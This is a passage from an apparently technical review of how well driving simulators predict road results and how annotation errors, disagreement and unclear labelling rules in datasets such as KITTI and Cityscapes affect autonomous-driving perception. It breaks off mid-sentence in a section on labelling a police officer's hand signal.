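In their 2026 mapping, Lambertenghi and colleagues counted 76 studies that used a full-size vehicle, most often to examine how the vehicle moves. García Daza, Izquierdo and colleagues (2023) ran a matched experiment in *Sim-to-real transfer and reality gap modeling in model predictive control*. They drove an automated Citroën C4 through real traffic on a 3-kilometre circuit with three roundabouts, and ran the same steering controller in the CARLA simulator. CARLA had no Citroën C4, so they simulated a Toyota Prius instead.

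The controller planned its steering by looking at four points on the path ahead. In one version the points were evenly spaced, and in the other they were closer together near the car. In road tests, the car strayed up to 42 centimetres from its path on the tightest bend with even spacing and 14 with uneven spacing. In simulation, the figures were 32 and 9. The simulation underestimated the error for both versions, but it correctly showed that uneven spacing was better.

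García Daza and colleagues compared whole drives using the Pearson correlation, which is 1 when two curves rise and fall together in exact proportion. The correlation for the angle of the front wheels was at least 0.99 on every section they analysed. The correlation for the distance from the path was 0.91 to 0.99 with even spacing, but only 0.50 to 0.81 with uneven spacing. They attribute the differences to the simplified vehicle model and CARLA. Measurement noise may also contribute, because the better version often strayed by only 6 or 7 centimetres and the positioning system was accurate to about 2 centimetres.

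The near-perfect steering correlation also conceals a difference. On the tightest bend, the unevenly spaced version turned the wheels by about 3.5 degrees on the road and by more than 6 in simulation. Pearson correlation ignores such differences in scale. If X is the real signal and Y the simulated one, it is

r = E[(X − μ_X)(Y − μ_Y)] / (σ_X σ_Y)

where μ is a signal's mean and σ its standard deviation. If Y is exactly 2X, the factor of 2 appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels, so r is still 1.

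The researchers therefore used a second score, the max normalized cross-correlation. It multiplies the two signals together, multiplies each signal by itself, and divides the first product by the larger of the other two. If Y is 2X, the score is 2 / 4 = 0.5. They also compared sideways jerk, the rate of change of sideways acceleration, which passengers feel as discomfort. For one roundabout, it scored 0.86 on the first measure and 0.29 on the second, because the real and simulated jerk had similar shapes but very different sizes.

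The experiment covered only steering, mostly at about 20 km/h, along a known path. It therefore cannot establish whether perception or actuation matters more in a full-size car.

### When the best in simulation is not the best in reality

Developers often use simulation to choose between versions of a system. The simulator can get every score wrong and still be useful for this if it ranks the versions correctly, as CARLA did with the two steering controllers. Sometimes the controller that ranks first in simulation does worse than the others on the real vehicle, which Maghsoumi and Fallah (2026) call a performance flip in *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap under Real-Time Constraints in Autonomous Racing*.

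Kellerman (2026), in *From Simulation to Reality*, describes an example from research by Xiangyiming Kong on the F1Tenth, a small racing car. Kong compared three controllers:

- Pure Pursuit steers towards a point a fixed distance ahead on the path.
- Model predictive control (MPC) uses a model of the car to predict its motion, and repeatedly works out the commands that will keep it closest to the path.
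- Model predictive contouring control (MPCC) also predicts, but may leave the path slightly to carry more speed through a corner.

MPCC set the best lap times in simulation, and Pure Pursuit had trouble with sharp turns. On the real car, Pure Pursuit performed fairly well, while neither MPC nor MPCC could complete a lap at the target speed.

The main cause was localisation. In a long, smooth corridor the car's laser scanner found few landmarks, and the estimated position lagged the true one by an average of 226 milliseconds. At 2 m/s, that lag puts the car 45 centimetres ahead of its estimated position. A controller that predicts the car's motion therefore starts its prediction from a point the car has already passed.

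Kong filtered the position estimates, compensated for the delay and penalised rapid steering on the straights. MPC then drove smoothly at up to 2 m/s. MPCC still failed because the onboard computer could update its commands only about 3 times a second, compared with 19 for the other two controllers. Even at 1 m/s, the car covered 33 centimetres between updates.

The harder developers optimise in simulation, the more likely it is that the ranking of controllers will change in the real world. Maghsoumi and Fallah explain that a controller tuned in simulation may come to depend on the simulator's errors, such as unrealistically smooth motion or perfect sensing. When developers compare many candidates, the one that scores best may then be the one that benefits most from those errors.

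They recommend adding delay and noise to the simulation in steps. A controller whose performance collapses after a small increase probably won't transfer. The amounts have to be realistic, though. Kong had added noise and delay to the simulation, and MPCC was still the fastest.

Racing cars run near the limit of their tyres' grip, where small errors have abrupt effects. Reversals between simulated and real results may therefore be less common in ordinary driving, but they also occur outside racing. In the hard scenario with the model car, the modular system passed all eight of its simulated runs, while the end-to-end system failed all five of its runs. The ranking reversed on the real track, where the end-to-end system passed every run and the modular one failed half.

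### Whether reconstructed scenes predict road results

Developers can reconstruct a simulated street from recordings of the real one instead of building it by hand. *Cam2Sim* (2026) tests whether this makes simulated test results more reliable. An end-to-end driving system drove three times each in the real setting, in plain CARLA, and in CARLA with camera images rendered from a reconstruction. It failed all three runs in plain CARLA and none of the others. Its paths were also closer to the real ones with the reconstructed images than in plain CARLA.

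The reconstruction removed three false alarms. The experiment gives no evidence about false confidence, because the system never failed in reality. A simulator that passed every system would have produced the same count. To show that reconstructed scenes can predict failures, researchers would need real runs in which the car fails.

*Sim2Val* (2025) covers more ordinary driving. The researchers took events such as intersections, bends and stops from on-road tests of an end-to-end system. For each event, they replayed two seconds of the recording in a simulator and then let the system drive for eight seconds. The simulated and on-road results correlated highly on measures such as how well the car kept to the middle of its lane and how far it was from the nearest road user at the end.

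Such a correlation is useful even if the simulated values are wrong. If the simulated car always drives 10 centimetres too far to the left, the paired runs reveal the offset and engineers can subtract it. They can then add many simulated runs to a few road runs and estimate the road average more precisely. If ρ is the correlation between paired results, the variance of the estimate can shrink to as little as

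1 − ρ²

of its value from the road runs alone. With ρ = 0.8, that is 0.36, which gives the same precision as 2.8 times as many road runs.

This works for averages over events like those in the paired drives. The simulated and real drives have only eight seconds to diverge, and a good correlation at bends and stops does not show that the simulator will reproduce a rare collision.

### What the literature leaves open about verdicts

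The 2026 mapping covers 235 studies selected from 4,195 publications. Of these, 179 (76%) proposed a way to reduce the simulation gap, and 56 only measured it. Almost all (222, or 94%) included some form of evaluation, and 132 compared simulation with reality directly or in matched conditions.

Lambertenghi and colleagues sorted the measures into four families: 107 studies compared sensor output or perception, 96 compared driving behaviour, 37 compared vehicle motion, and 34 compared safety outcomes such as collisions. Only 61 studies used measures from at least two families, nine from three or more, and three from all four. Only eight reported pass or fail results or how often the system had to hand over control.

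Even a study that uses all four families may not connect them. A team could report better images and fewer collisions without showing that the better images led to fewer collisions. Lambertenghi and colleagues could not determine from their data how many studies had shown that a difference in the sensors changed the car's behaviour and, as a result, the verdict.

They call for paired tests that report all four combinations of pass and fail. The earlier example of 100 scenarios, with 10 failures in each setting and 4 in both, shows why:

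| | Fails on the track | Passes on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Fails in simulation | 4 | 6 |
| Passes in simulation | 6 | 84 |

The car fails on the track in 6 of the 90 scenarios it passes in simulation (about 7%) and passes on the track in 6 of the 10 it fails in simulation (60%). Engineers need the first percentage to decide whether to trust a simulated pass, and the second to decide whether to investigate a simulated failure. Both percentages depend on the choice of scenarios, because the result is most likely to change between simulation and track when the car only just passes or fails.

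Companies with large test fleets may have such tables, but the mapping would miss them because it covers only peer-reviewed work published since 2018. Outsiders can rarely compile their own from the published studies, because 188 of the 235 released no code, data or other test material.

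## Missing and misplaced annotations

Recorded scenes avoid the simulator's errors, but the people and software that label them leave objects out and put boxes in the wrong place.

### How people and software label a scene

Annotators label a camera image by drawing a rectangle around each object and picking its class from a list. For a lidar scan, they move and turn a three-dimensional box until its sides line up with the points recorded from the object. The scan often covers only one or two sides of a car, so the annotator may have to assume a standard length for the car.

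The usual measure of how well two boxes agree is intersection over union (IoU), the area they share divided by the total area they cover. If two boxes have the same size and one is shifted sideways by a fraction f of its width, then

IoU = (1 − f) / (1 + f)

A shift of a third of the width gives an IoU of 0.5.

Drawing every bounding box by hand is slow, so in large projects a detector usually proposes the boxes and people correct them. Kassem Sbeyti, Holstein and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention* that the detector gives a confidence score for each object's class, but not for the position of the box's edges. A reviewer will easily spot a cyclist labelled as a tram, but may overlook a box that cuts off the cyclist's back wheel.

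In one study, 120 people corrected proposed boxes on images from KITTI, a driving dataset from 2012. With an ordinary display, participants were less likely to change a box when the detector's estimate of its position was uncertain, although these boxes needed the most correction. When the colour of the border showed the uncertainty, they were more likely to change these boxes. The average intersection over union (IoU) with boxes carefully redrawn by the researchers rose from 88.3% to 89.0%. The time per image fell from 26.7 to 24.8 seconds, though that difference may be due to chance. KITTI's original labels had an IoU of 84.7% with the redrawn boxes, equivalent to shifting every box sideways by about 8% of its width.

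### Three kinds of error

Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, labelled KITTI and Cityscapes, a set of city street scenes from 2016, a second time. They compared the new boxes with the original ones and counted three kinds of error:

- An object is missing if it has a new box and no original box overlaps that box by an IoU of more than 0.1.
- A box is misplaced if the best-fitting original box has an IoU between 0.1 and 0.5 with the new one.
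- A class is wrong if the two boxes have an IoU above 0.7 but carry different classes.

If the original annotators overlooked the woman behind the van, her annotation is missing. If they drew a box around only her head and shoulders, the annotation is misplaced, and if they labeled her a cyclist, the class is wrong. The boundaries between these errors are not exact. When two people stand close together and only one has a box, that box may overlap the other person enough for the comparison to record a misplaced box instead of a missing one. A box shifted sideways by a quarter of its width still has an IoU of 0.6 and does not count as an error.

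### What the second labelling found

Penquitt and colleagues divided the annotation into small tasks. One annotator searched an image for a single class, such as pedestrians, and put a point on everything that might belong to it. Two more annotators saw these points and added any that were missing. For each point, one annotator drew a box and another checked it. At least 11 annotators then chose a class for each box or answered that they could not tell. Experts searched for remaining omissions, tightened loose boxes and merged duplicates. The comparison included only boxes for which the annotators' answers gave one class a probability above 50%.

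KITTI grew from 39,597 to 63,348 objects, or 60%. Most of the additions were cars, but the number of seated people rose fastest, from 222 to 1,030. Cityscapes grew only from 62,649 to 65,856 objects, or 5.1%, and bicycles made up two-thirds of the increase. The original annotators may have covered some of these bicycles with group labels, which the comparison left out.

Experts counted every visible object in 600 KITTI images and 500 Cityscapes images to estimate how many objects each set of labels lacked. KITTI's original labels omitted 41.5% of the objects, and the new ones omitted 11.6%. For Cityscapes, the rate fell from 11.1% to 3.8%. Only one expert checked each image, so the true rates may be somewhat higher.

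The next table lists the errors in the original labels, with percentages relative to the original number of objects. "Large and clear" objects are at least 40 pixels high and have a class probability of at least 80%.

| Dataset and objects counted | Missing | Misplaced | Wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI, all | 22,710 (57.4%) | 7,167 (18.1%) | 1,026 (2.6%) |
| KITTI, large and clear | 961 (2.4%) | 2,174 (5.5%) | 479 (1.2%) |
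| Cityscapes, all | 5,249 (8.4%) | 2,385 (3.8%) | 85 (0.1%) |
| Cityscapes, large and clear | 2,229 (3.6%) | 1,318 (2.1%) | 56 (0.1%) |

Penquitt and colleagues conclude that missing objects are the main problem, which is true of the full count. Among KITTI's large, clear objects, however, misplaced boxes outnumber missing ones by more than two to one. The Cityscapes figures probably understate misplaced boxes and wrong classes, because annotators only added new boxes to the training images and did not redraw the original ones.

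### Small objects and "don't care" regions

KITTI's missing objects fall from 57.4% to 2.4% of the original count mainly because most of them are small. Another large influence is KITTI's "don't care" regions, parts of an image in which the original annotators deliberately labelled nothing. Adding up the counts that Penquitt and colleagues give for KITTI's training and validation images shows how much each factor contributes:

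| Missing objects counted | Whole image | Outside "don't care" regions |
|---|---|---|
| All | 22,710 (57.4%) | 6,650 (16.8%) |
| Clear, any size | 13,105 (33.1%) | 3,241 (8.2%) |
| Large, clear or not | 1,179 (3.0%) | 545 (1.4%) |
| Large and clear | 961 (2.4%) | 397 (1.0%) |

The "don't care" regions contain 71% of the missing objects, and only about 4% of those are at least 40 pixels high. Whether these omissions do harm depends on how developers use the data. A scoring program that skips the regions will not penalise a detector for finding a car there. But if a developer trains a detector on the images without masking the regions, it learns to treat them as empty.

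Objects that look small in an image can matter for safety. With a focal length of 720 pixels, roughly that of KITTI's cameras, a person 1.7 metres tall appears 40 pixels high at 31 metres. A car doing 20 m/s on a wet road needs about 41 metres to stop, and at that distance the same person is only 30 pixels high. A count restricted to large objects therefore leaves out the person at the distance where the car has to start braking.

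### Boxes that match the wrong moment

Justo Miro, af Klinteberg and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving*, found a source of misplaced boxes that careful drawing does not prevent. A rotating lidar typically takes 100 milliseconds to sweep its surroundings, but a dataset gives all the boxes for that sweep a single time. A car at 30 m/s (108 km/h) moves 3 metres during the sweep. If the annotator fits its box to points that the lidar captured Δt after the stated time, the box is too far forward by

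e = v · Δt

where v is the car's speed. In one scene from Argoverse 2, a public driving dataset, the box matched points captured 30 milliseconds late. At 30 m/s, that delay would put it 90 centimetres ahead of the car. With several lidars the problem is easier to see, because each may catch the car at a different moment and the car then appears in several places at once. The annotator has to choose one.

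Correcting the box requires the car's motion, which the dataset does not state. For each object, the researchers' program estimates it as follows:

1. It enlarges the original boxes, by more for faster objects, and collects the lidar points inside them.
2. It assumes a position, heading, speed, turning rate and acceleration for the object at each labelled time, starting from values based on the original boxes.
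3. It moves every point to where it would have been at the labelled time. If the car is driving straight at a constant speed, a point captured Δt late moves back by v · Δt.
4. It scores the assumed values. The score improves if more of the moved points lie inside the box and close to its sides, and if the boxes follow a path that a vehicle could drive.
5. It changes the values step by step and keeps any change that improves the score.

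The score also slightly favours boxes farther from the recording car, because a lidar detects the near side of an object and the box should extend behind that side.

Justo Miro and colleagues ran the program on ten sequences from each of three datasets: Argoverse 2, MAN TruckScenes and one of their own. The original boxes were up to 2.5 metres from the corrected ones. Errors along the direction of travel had a standard deviation of 0.45 to 0.85 metres. These figures don't describe the datasets as a whole, because they cover only objects moving at 3 m/s or more, and the Argoverse sequences were the ten with the fastest traffic.

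The corrected boxes contained 17.5% to 30.5% more of the moved points than the original ones. This is weak evidence that the corrections are right, since the program searches for boxes that contain more points, and the researchers had no independent measurement of where the cars were. The pattern of errors in the original boxes is more convincing. The errors grew with speed but not with distance, and they were two to three times larger along the direction of travel than across it. In Argoverse 2, where the points were recorded after the stated time, boxes tended to be too far forward. In the other two datasets, the lidars scanned most of the traffic before the stated time, and boxes tended to be too far back.

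The program was too slow to correct a whole benchmark, so Justo Miro and colleagues estimated the effect on scores by treating the Argoverse 2 labels as correct and adding random errors of the size they had measured. They scored VoxelNeXt, a lidar detector, on average precision, which runs from 0 to 100, rewards finding labelled objects and penalizes reporting anything else. Its score fell by 4.5 points, from 30.5 to 26.0. That is almost twice its original lead over FSD, an earlier detector that had scored 28.2.

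This does not mean that FSD is the better detector, because the researchers did not rescore FSD on the altered labels, and it would probably have lost points too. The added errors were also random, whereas the timing error tends to push boxes in one direction.

### How wrong labels affect scores

A scoring program matches each detection to a label of the same class if their boxes overlap enough. It counts unmatched detections as false and unmatched labels as missed objects. Suppose ten pedestrians are in view but the annotators labelled only eight. A detector that finds all ten is charged with two false detections, so its precision (the share of its detections that count as correct) is 80%. A detector that finds only the eight labelled pedestrians has 100% precision. Both detectors find every labelled pedestrian, so the second scores better even though it misses two people.

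A misplaced label can cause a correct detection to be counted as two errors. If the label for a car 4.5 metres long is 90 centimetres too far forward, its IoU with a perfectly placed detection is 0.67. A benchmark that requires 0.7 will record a false detection and a missed car. A label with the wrong class has the same effect, because the benchmark matches detections only to labels of the same class.

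In *AutoVDC*, Vasa, Ramadwar and colleagues (2025) measured how much annotation errors can lower a detector's test scores. They added 758 errors to the KITTI labels they used for testing, including shifted boxes, swapped classes, deleted labels and boxes around nothing. The same detector's average precision fell from 0.38 to 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, and its average recall (the share of labelled objects it found) fell from 0.54 to 0.36.

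### How wrong labels affect training

During training, the program treats unlabelled parts of an image as background. If the detector reports a woman who has no label, the program adjusts the detector to make it less likely to report someone like her.

The effect of a misplaced box depends on whether the errors have a common direction. A detector that trains by minimising squared error learns to predict the average label for each kind of input:

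predicted position = true position + average label error

If some annotators place boxes too far forward and others too far back, the average error approaches zero as the dataset grows. The lidar timing error does not cancel in this way. A detector trained on labels with this error may place a fast car ahead 90 centimetres too far forward, so the planner will overestimate the gap by the same amount. The test will not reveal this if its labels contain the same error, because the detector's output will match them.

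Penquitt and colleagues trained three detectors on KITTI's original labels. The detectors' average precision was between 65 and 79 on those labels, but only about 27 on the new ones. Training on the new labels raised average precision on the new labels by 27 to 34 points and lowered it on the original ones by 36 to 44. In Cityscapes, where the two sets of labels differ less, no score changed by more than 1.5 points.

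The detectors trained on KITTI had learned its labelling conventions, including leaving distant traffic unlabelled. Their low scores on the new labels therefore partly reflect a change in what counts as an object. The choice of labels also affected which detector ranked first. Grounding DINO, which had not trained on KITTI's labels, improved from 29.2 to 39.4 and moved from fourth to first among six detectors. Penquitt and colleagues describe the rankings as largely stable, which fits their results on everyday photographs better than those on KITTI.

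### Searching for errors automatically

Most automatic searches for label errors compare the labels with a detector's output and flag disagreements, many of which are the detector's own mistakes. When Penquitt and colleagues flagged every KITTI detection that had no matching label, they caught almost all of the real label errors, but only 1.8% of the flags (about one in 56) were correct.

Ranking the flags by the detector's confidence helped most. At the best cut-off, 57% of the flags in KITTI were correct and the search found 62% of the errors. In Cityscapes, 28% of the flags were correct and the search found 44% of the errors. Three more elaborate methods did worse on both datasets, although one of them did better on KITTI's large, clear errors. The researchers chose each cut-off using the known errors. A developer who doesn't know the errors would probably choose a less effective one.

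Vasa and colleagues added a vision-language model, which answers questions about images, to check whether the box fitted the object after a detector had flagged a disagreement. They trained this model on artificial errors and tested it on KITTI labels, about 30% of which they had altered. It found 92% of the errors, and 94% of its flags were correct. It also flagged 71 of the unaltered labels, of which 39 (55%) were real errors, mostly boxes around completely hidden objects. The number of errors it missed among the unaltered labels is unknown.

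Part of this drop occurs because real errors are rarer. Let q be the share of labels that are wrong, r the share of wrong labels that the search flags, and f the share of correct labels that it flags by mistake. The share of flags that are correct is then

q · r / (q · r + (1 − q) · f)

With q = 0.30, the results on artificial errors imply that f is about 0.025. If only 2% of the labels were wrong, 43% of the same search's flags would be correct. A high score on a heavily altered dataset is therefore a poor guide to how much work reviewers would have on a dataset with few errors.

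The vision-language models also differed in which errors they could recognise. Without special training, GPT-4.1 recognised 95% of the wrong classes among the flagged labels but only 59% of the misplaced boxes. Llama recognised 14% of the misplaced boxes before training on such errors and 90% afterwards. These models date from early 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may need less training.

Consistent errors are harder to find because a detector can learn them. If every fast car in the training data has its box too far forward, the detector will put it there too, and comparing its boxes with the annotations won't reveal the error. Justo Miro and colleagues' program avoids this problem by checking the annotated boxes against the capture times of the lidar points and the way vehicles move.

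### What money and care can remove

Penquitt and colleagues paid €22,500 for 5,000 hours of annotation, at €4.50 an hour, for KITTI, Cityscapes and two sets of everyday photographs. Their average times imply at least six minutes of work for each KITTI image, not counting the experts' time. That is practical for a test set, but not for everything a fleet records. At that rate, one hour of driving with six cameras, each taking ten images a second, would require at least 21,600 hours of annotation.

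Paying for additional annotators on selected data can remove most of the missing labels for large, clear objects, as well as obvious class errors. It cannot remove the lidar timing error, because the additional annotators would fit their boxes to the same late points. Correcting this error requires software that accounts for motion and a record of when the lidar captured each point. Most public datasets don't include this record, so outsiders can hardly tell whether the boxes in them have the error.

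Extra annotation work brings diminishing returns on small and half-hidden objects. The new KITTI labels had been through several annotators and an expert search, yet they lacked some objects that the original annotators had found. The original labels contained 849 boxes that the new labels did not, and reviewers judged 594 of them valid. Restoring those whose class five more annotators could agree on reduced the share of visible objects missing from the new labels from 11.6% to 10.6%. More searching would find some of the rest, but it would not settle cases in which people disagree about what the same few pixels show.

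## When annotators disagree or the rule is unclear

Suppose the woman behind the van has a bicycle with her. The van hides her legs and the bicycle's wheels, and 11 careful annotators study the image for as long as they like. Seven call her a pedestrian and four call her a cyclist. The visible part of the scene fits both answers, so they disagree even though nobody has overlooked anything.

A label is mistaken if the annotator would withdraw it after a second look. A case is ambiguous if careful annotators still disagree after a second look because the data do not settle the answer. Relabelling corrects a mistake, but in an ambiguous case it only replaces one defensible answer with another.

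The votes give a first hint of why annotators disagree. If ten choose pedestrian and one chooses tram, the one probably made a mistake. A split of seven to four is harder to interpret. The annotators may be unable to see whether the woman is riding the bicycle, or they may all see that she is pushing it but disagree about which class that puts her in. A sentence in the annotation guide specifying the class would resolve the second disagreement but not the first, so developers can add one and see whether the split remains.

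### Soft labels

A soft label keeps the votes by giving each class the share of annotators who chose it:

P(pedestrian) = 7/11 ≈ 0.64

P(cyclist) = 4/11 ≈ 0.36

A hard label keeps only the class that most annotators chose, so it sets the probability of a pedestrian to 1 even though 4 of the 11 annotators disagreed. Pedestrian is still the best single answer, so any detector that has to name one class will disagree with at least 4 annotators on this image.

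The choice of label changes what a model learns. Classifiers usually train by minimising cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the model gives less probability to the labelled class. If q is the probability that the model gives to "pedestrian", the penalty under the soft label is

L(q) = −(7/11) · ln q − (4/11) · ln(1 − q)

Under the soft label, the penalty is lowest when the model's output probability q is 7/11, so the model learns to match the annotators' split. Under the hard label, the penalty is −ln q, which keeps falling until q reaches 1. Measured against the soft label, a model that outputs 99% has a penalty of 1.68, compared with 0.66 for one that outputs 64%.

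The model's overconfidence matters because cyclists usually move faster than pedestrians. If the woman is 3 metres from the car's lane, she reaches it in 2 seconds walking at 1.5 m/s, but in 0.6 seconds riding at 5 m/s. Slowing down early is much easier to justify when the planner receives a 36% chance of a cyclist than when it receives 1%.

Majority voting can do even more harm here than asking a single person. For example, a training set might contain many such images, with each annotator independently choosing "pedestrian" with probability 7/11. If one annotator labels each image, about 64% of the labels will be "pedestrian", and a model that fits them will assign "pedestrian" a probability of about 64%. If 11 annotators vote on each image and the developer keeps only the majority label, about 83% of the labels will be "pedestrian", so the developer pays for 11 times as many answers and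 gets a less accurate measure of the disagreement.

Eleven votes are still a small sample. If they split seven to four, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all annotators who would choose "pedestrian" runs from about 35% to 85%. Penquitt and colleagues, who relabelled KITTI and other datasets to produce soft labels, collected 11 more answers for ambiguous objects. If those split the same way, the interval would narrow to between 43% and 80%.

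How a developer asks the question also affects the votes. Penquitt and colleagues showed annotators each box with a proposed class, which people tend to accept when they are unsure. To measure this bias, the researchers repeated some of the work without proposals. The bias was evident in two sets of everyday photographs but weak or absent in KITTI. A statistical correction removed up to about half of it. Even a small bias can change the outcome of a close vote. If two of the seven annotators who chose "pedestrian" did so only because it was proposed, the unbiased result would be six to five for "cyclist".

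A soft label also measures what people perceive, not the chance that they are right. The woman is either riding or walking, and seven votes in 11 for walking do not make it 64% likely that she is walking. Penquitt and colleagues report that their soft labels agree well with human perception and that current detectors' confidence does not. Human perception is a useful standard when nothing better exists, but if the next second of the recording shows her stepping out on foot, that later frame is better evidence than any number of votes on the earlier one.

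### Where a half-seen car ends

Annotators can agree on an object's class and still disagree on its position. When a lidar scans a car from directly behind, it records the rear and the width but not the front. One annotator may take the car for a small hatchback 3.6 metres long, and another for an estate car of 5.1 metres. Their boxes share a rear edge, but the centres are 75 centimetres apart and the front edges 1.5 metres. The IoU is 3.6 / 5.1, or 0.71. A benchmark that requires 0.7 would barely count the boxes as a match, and if they also differed by 5% in width, they would fall below the threshold.

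The front edge hardly matters to a car that is following, but it does to one that is overtaking and has to decide when it can pull back in.

The equivalent of a soft label for position is an average and a spread for each edge. A detector can learn both from ordinary boxes if it predicts a position μ and a standard deviation σ, and trains on the penalty

L(μ, σ) = (x − μ)² / (2σ²) + ln σ

where x is the labelled position of the edge. Over many similar cars, the penalty is lowest when μ is the average label and σ is the standard deviation of the labels around it. The detector therefore learns a small σ for the rear edge and a large one for the front.

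A detector can learn how uncertain the position of a car's front edge is only if the labels vary as much as real cars do. Suppose the annotation guide tells everyone to assume a length of 4.5 metres. The annotators now agree perfectly, and the detector learns to be confident about where the front edge is, even though real cars still vary in length. Such a convention improves every measure of agreement but makes the labels less informative.

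It works better to take the length from later frames. If the recording car pulls alongside the other car, the lidar measures that car's full length, and the annotator can use that length in the earlier frames so that each box is correct. The earlier frames still don't show the front of the car, but the detector learns from the spread of true lengths how uncertain its estimates should be.

### Which action is acceptable

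Two careful drivers can agree on everything in a scene and still respond differently. For example, both may slow for a shopping trolley in the lane, but one stays behind it and the other steers round it.

In *CoLT-Drive*, Tang, Cui and colleagues (2026) measured how often people disagree about this. They took images of 29 driving scenes and inserted 50 types of unusual object, including animals, debris, complete blockages and harmless distractions such as plastic bags. Each action in their benchmark pairs a speed choice, such as "slow down", "yield" or "stop", with a steering choice, such as "keep lane" or "nudge left". Each label is a set of acceptable pairs. If an object sits towards the left of the lane, for example, the set may include slowing down and nudging right, but it will not include nudging left.

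Three reviewers worked separately through 1,768 images using the same written guide. They produced identical sets for 78.5% of the images. For the other 21.5%, about 380 images, they went through the pairs one by one until they agreed.

Identical sets are a strict test, because reviewers who differ on a single pair count as disagreeing. Tang and colleagues therefore also report Krippendorff's alpha, which allows for partial overlap:

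α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the average distance between two reviewers' sets for the same image, and D_e is the distance expected if the sets were shuffled among the images. Identical sets have a distance of 0, and sets with nothing in common have a distance of 1. If one reviewer accepts only stopping and another accepts stopping or yielding, the distance on the researchers' scale is 0.67. The researchers obtained α = 0.825, so the reviewers' disagreement was about a sixth of what chance would produce.

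The reviewers reached a consensus on every image, which suggests that some of their differences were oversights or different readings of the guide, so 21.5% should not be read as the share of hazards with no settled answer. The images also don't represent ordinary driving, since each contains an object chosen to be unusual and all come from the same few scenes. Still, drivers whose recordings serve as training data probably differ more than the reviewers did, because they lack the reviewers' guide and short list of actions and must decide under time pressure from traffic.

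A set of acceptable actions suits this kind of disagreement better than an average or a vote. Suppose a fallen tree lies in the middle of a wide road, and half of the recorded drivers pass 2 metres to the left of its centre and half 2 metres to the right. A model trained to minimise squared error on the path will learn the average, which goes straight through the tree. A soft label that gives each side 50% avoids this, provided the car then commits to one side. But if 4 drivers in 11 would pass a child at the kerb without slowing, a soft label would give that action a probability of 36%, while a set of acceptable actions can exclude it however many drivers would do it.

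The set of safe actions also has to change with the surroundings. Tang and colleagues made a second version of each image without the moving vehicles and added the actions that became safe once those vehicles were gone. A developer who labels only the object, ignoring the traffic beside it, cannot determine the safe actions for either version.

### What the instructions leave out

Much disagreement comes from unclear labelling rules rather than from what annotators can see. Every annotator recognises the life-size person on a bus-shelter poster as a picture, but they still need a rule for labelling it. Labelling it as a pedestrian may teach the car to brake for advertisements, while leaving it unlabelled may make the detector slower to report a real person waiting at the shelter. Annotators could also mark the poster as a "don't care" region like those in KITTI.

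The labeling guide has to state whether a person pushing a bicycle gets one box around both or a separate box for each, and whether "cyclist" means someone who is riding or anyone who has a bicycle. If two teams of annotators use different meanings of "cyclist", a model trained on both sets of labels will make uncertain predictions for every pushed bicycle. The developer will think the images are ambiguous, when the problem is the inconsistent labels.

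With a half-hidden child, the rule affects where the car believes the child to be. Annotators can draw the box around the visible part or around the whole body as they imagine it. If a van hides the lower 50 centimetres of a child 1.1 metres tall, the first box covers only 55% of the second. Some camera systems estimate distance from the lower edge of the box, on the assumption that it touches the road:

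distance = f · h / y

Here f is the focal length in pixels, h is the height of the camera above the road, and y is the number of pixels between the horizon and the lower edge of the box. With f = 720 and h = 1.5 metres, the feet of a child 15 metres away are 72 pixels below the horizon. If the annotator draws the box around exactly what is visible, it ends where the van begins, 48 pixels below the horizon. The formula then gives 22.5 metres, so the car overestimates the distance by half.

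The labelling guide also needs a threshold for when to leave a person unlabelled. A rule against labelling anyone who is more than 80% hidden will save annotators a lot of guesswork, but it will also train the detector to ignore a child who is just coming into view, with only a hand or a shoe visible, when an early warning would be most valuable.

*Automotive Perception Software Development* (Heyn, Habibullah and colleagues, 2023) documents how the car industry handled such questions. It draws on seven group interviews, held between December 2021 and April 2022, with 19 people from three car or truck makers, a supplier and an annotation company. One interviewee considered boxes a few pixels out a minor problem compared with classes that changed from one image to the next because "hundreds of annotation people have interpreted the specifications differently".

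At a workshop with 25 practitioners, five of whom had also taken part in the interviews, consistency received more votes than any other annotation problem. It received about five of the 31 votes, compared with four for correctness and none for pixel precision.

Interviewees also gave reasons for this. Buyers of annotations could not define the quality they wanted in measurable terms. One interviewee said customers would ask for a system that never missed a pedestrian, which doesn't help an annotator decide how to label the poster. Another did not know whether annotators should commit to an answer in doubtful cases or mark them as unclear. Some projects also set time limits, such as the 20 seconds per image that Heyn and colleagues give as an example, and an annotator in a hurry is less likely to stop and query the guide. Methods existed for testing whether annotators agreed, but the researchers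 saw no sign that the companies used them.

The study's interviews covered a small group in one country and are now more than four years old. Some later research addresses the same problems directly. Penquitt and colleagues let annotators answer that they could not tell when they were unsure, and Tang and colleagues published their reviewers' rate of agreement. Both teams built research benchmarks, though, so their work doesn't show what carmakers now require from annotation companies.

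### An officer's signal at a junction

Cases where the annotators all agree on a wrong label are harder. On 8 May 2026 a Waymo robotaxi approached a junction where police were directing traffic by hand. According to TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi*, which retells Waymo's recall filing, an officer signalled the car to stop and it stopped at the line. Crossing traffic then hid the officer from its sensors. The junction appeared clear, so the car drove in and collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction.

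Waymo completed a software update on 6 November and filed the recall on 19 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The recall appears to cover the whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles, according to Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

According to press accounts, the filing does not attribute the crash to annotation. TecnoAndroid attributes it to the system keeping no memory of the gesture, but the fault could have been in perception, in planning or in the connection between them. The crash is relevant here because it shows a limit of labels that describe one frame at a time.

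If 11 annotators saw only the frame in which a lorry hides the officer and the way ahead looks clear, all 11 might well say the car should go, and a soft label would record no uncertainty. The officer's order still held, but the frame doesn't show it, so showing the annotators a few earlier frames would help, while adding more annotators would not.

Recordings of human drivers contain the right answer, since a driver who has been told to stop will wait, but a model that sees only the current frame cannot use it. If, in a hypothetical training set, the driver is waiting for a hidden officer in 10 of 1,000 frames of clear junctions, the model will learn that driving on is right 99% of the time. Tang and colleagues' benchmark provides one image and the car's recent motion. The motion would show that the car had stopped, but not why, and Tang and colleagues treat whatever happens after the immediate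 response as outside the scope of a single-frame decision.

To express the order, an annotator has to label the sequence. Let s_t be the officer's signal at time t and m_t the instruction in force:

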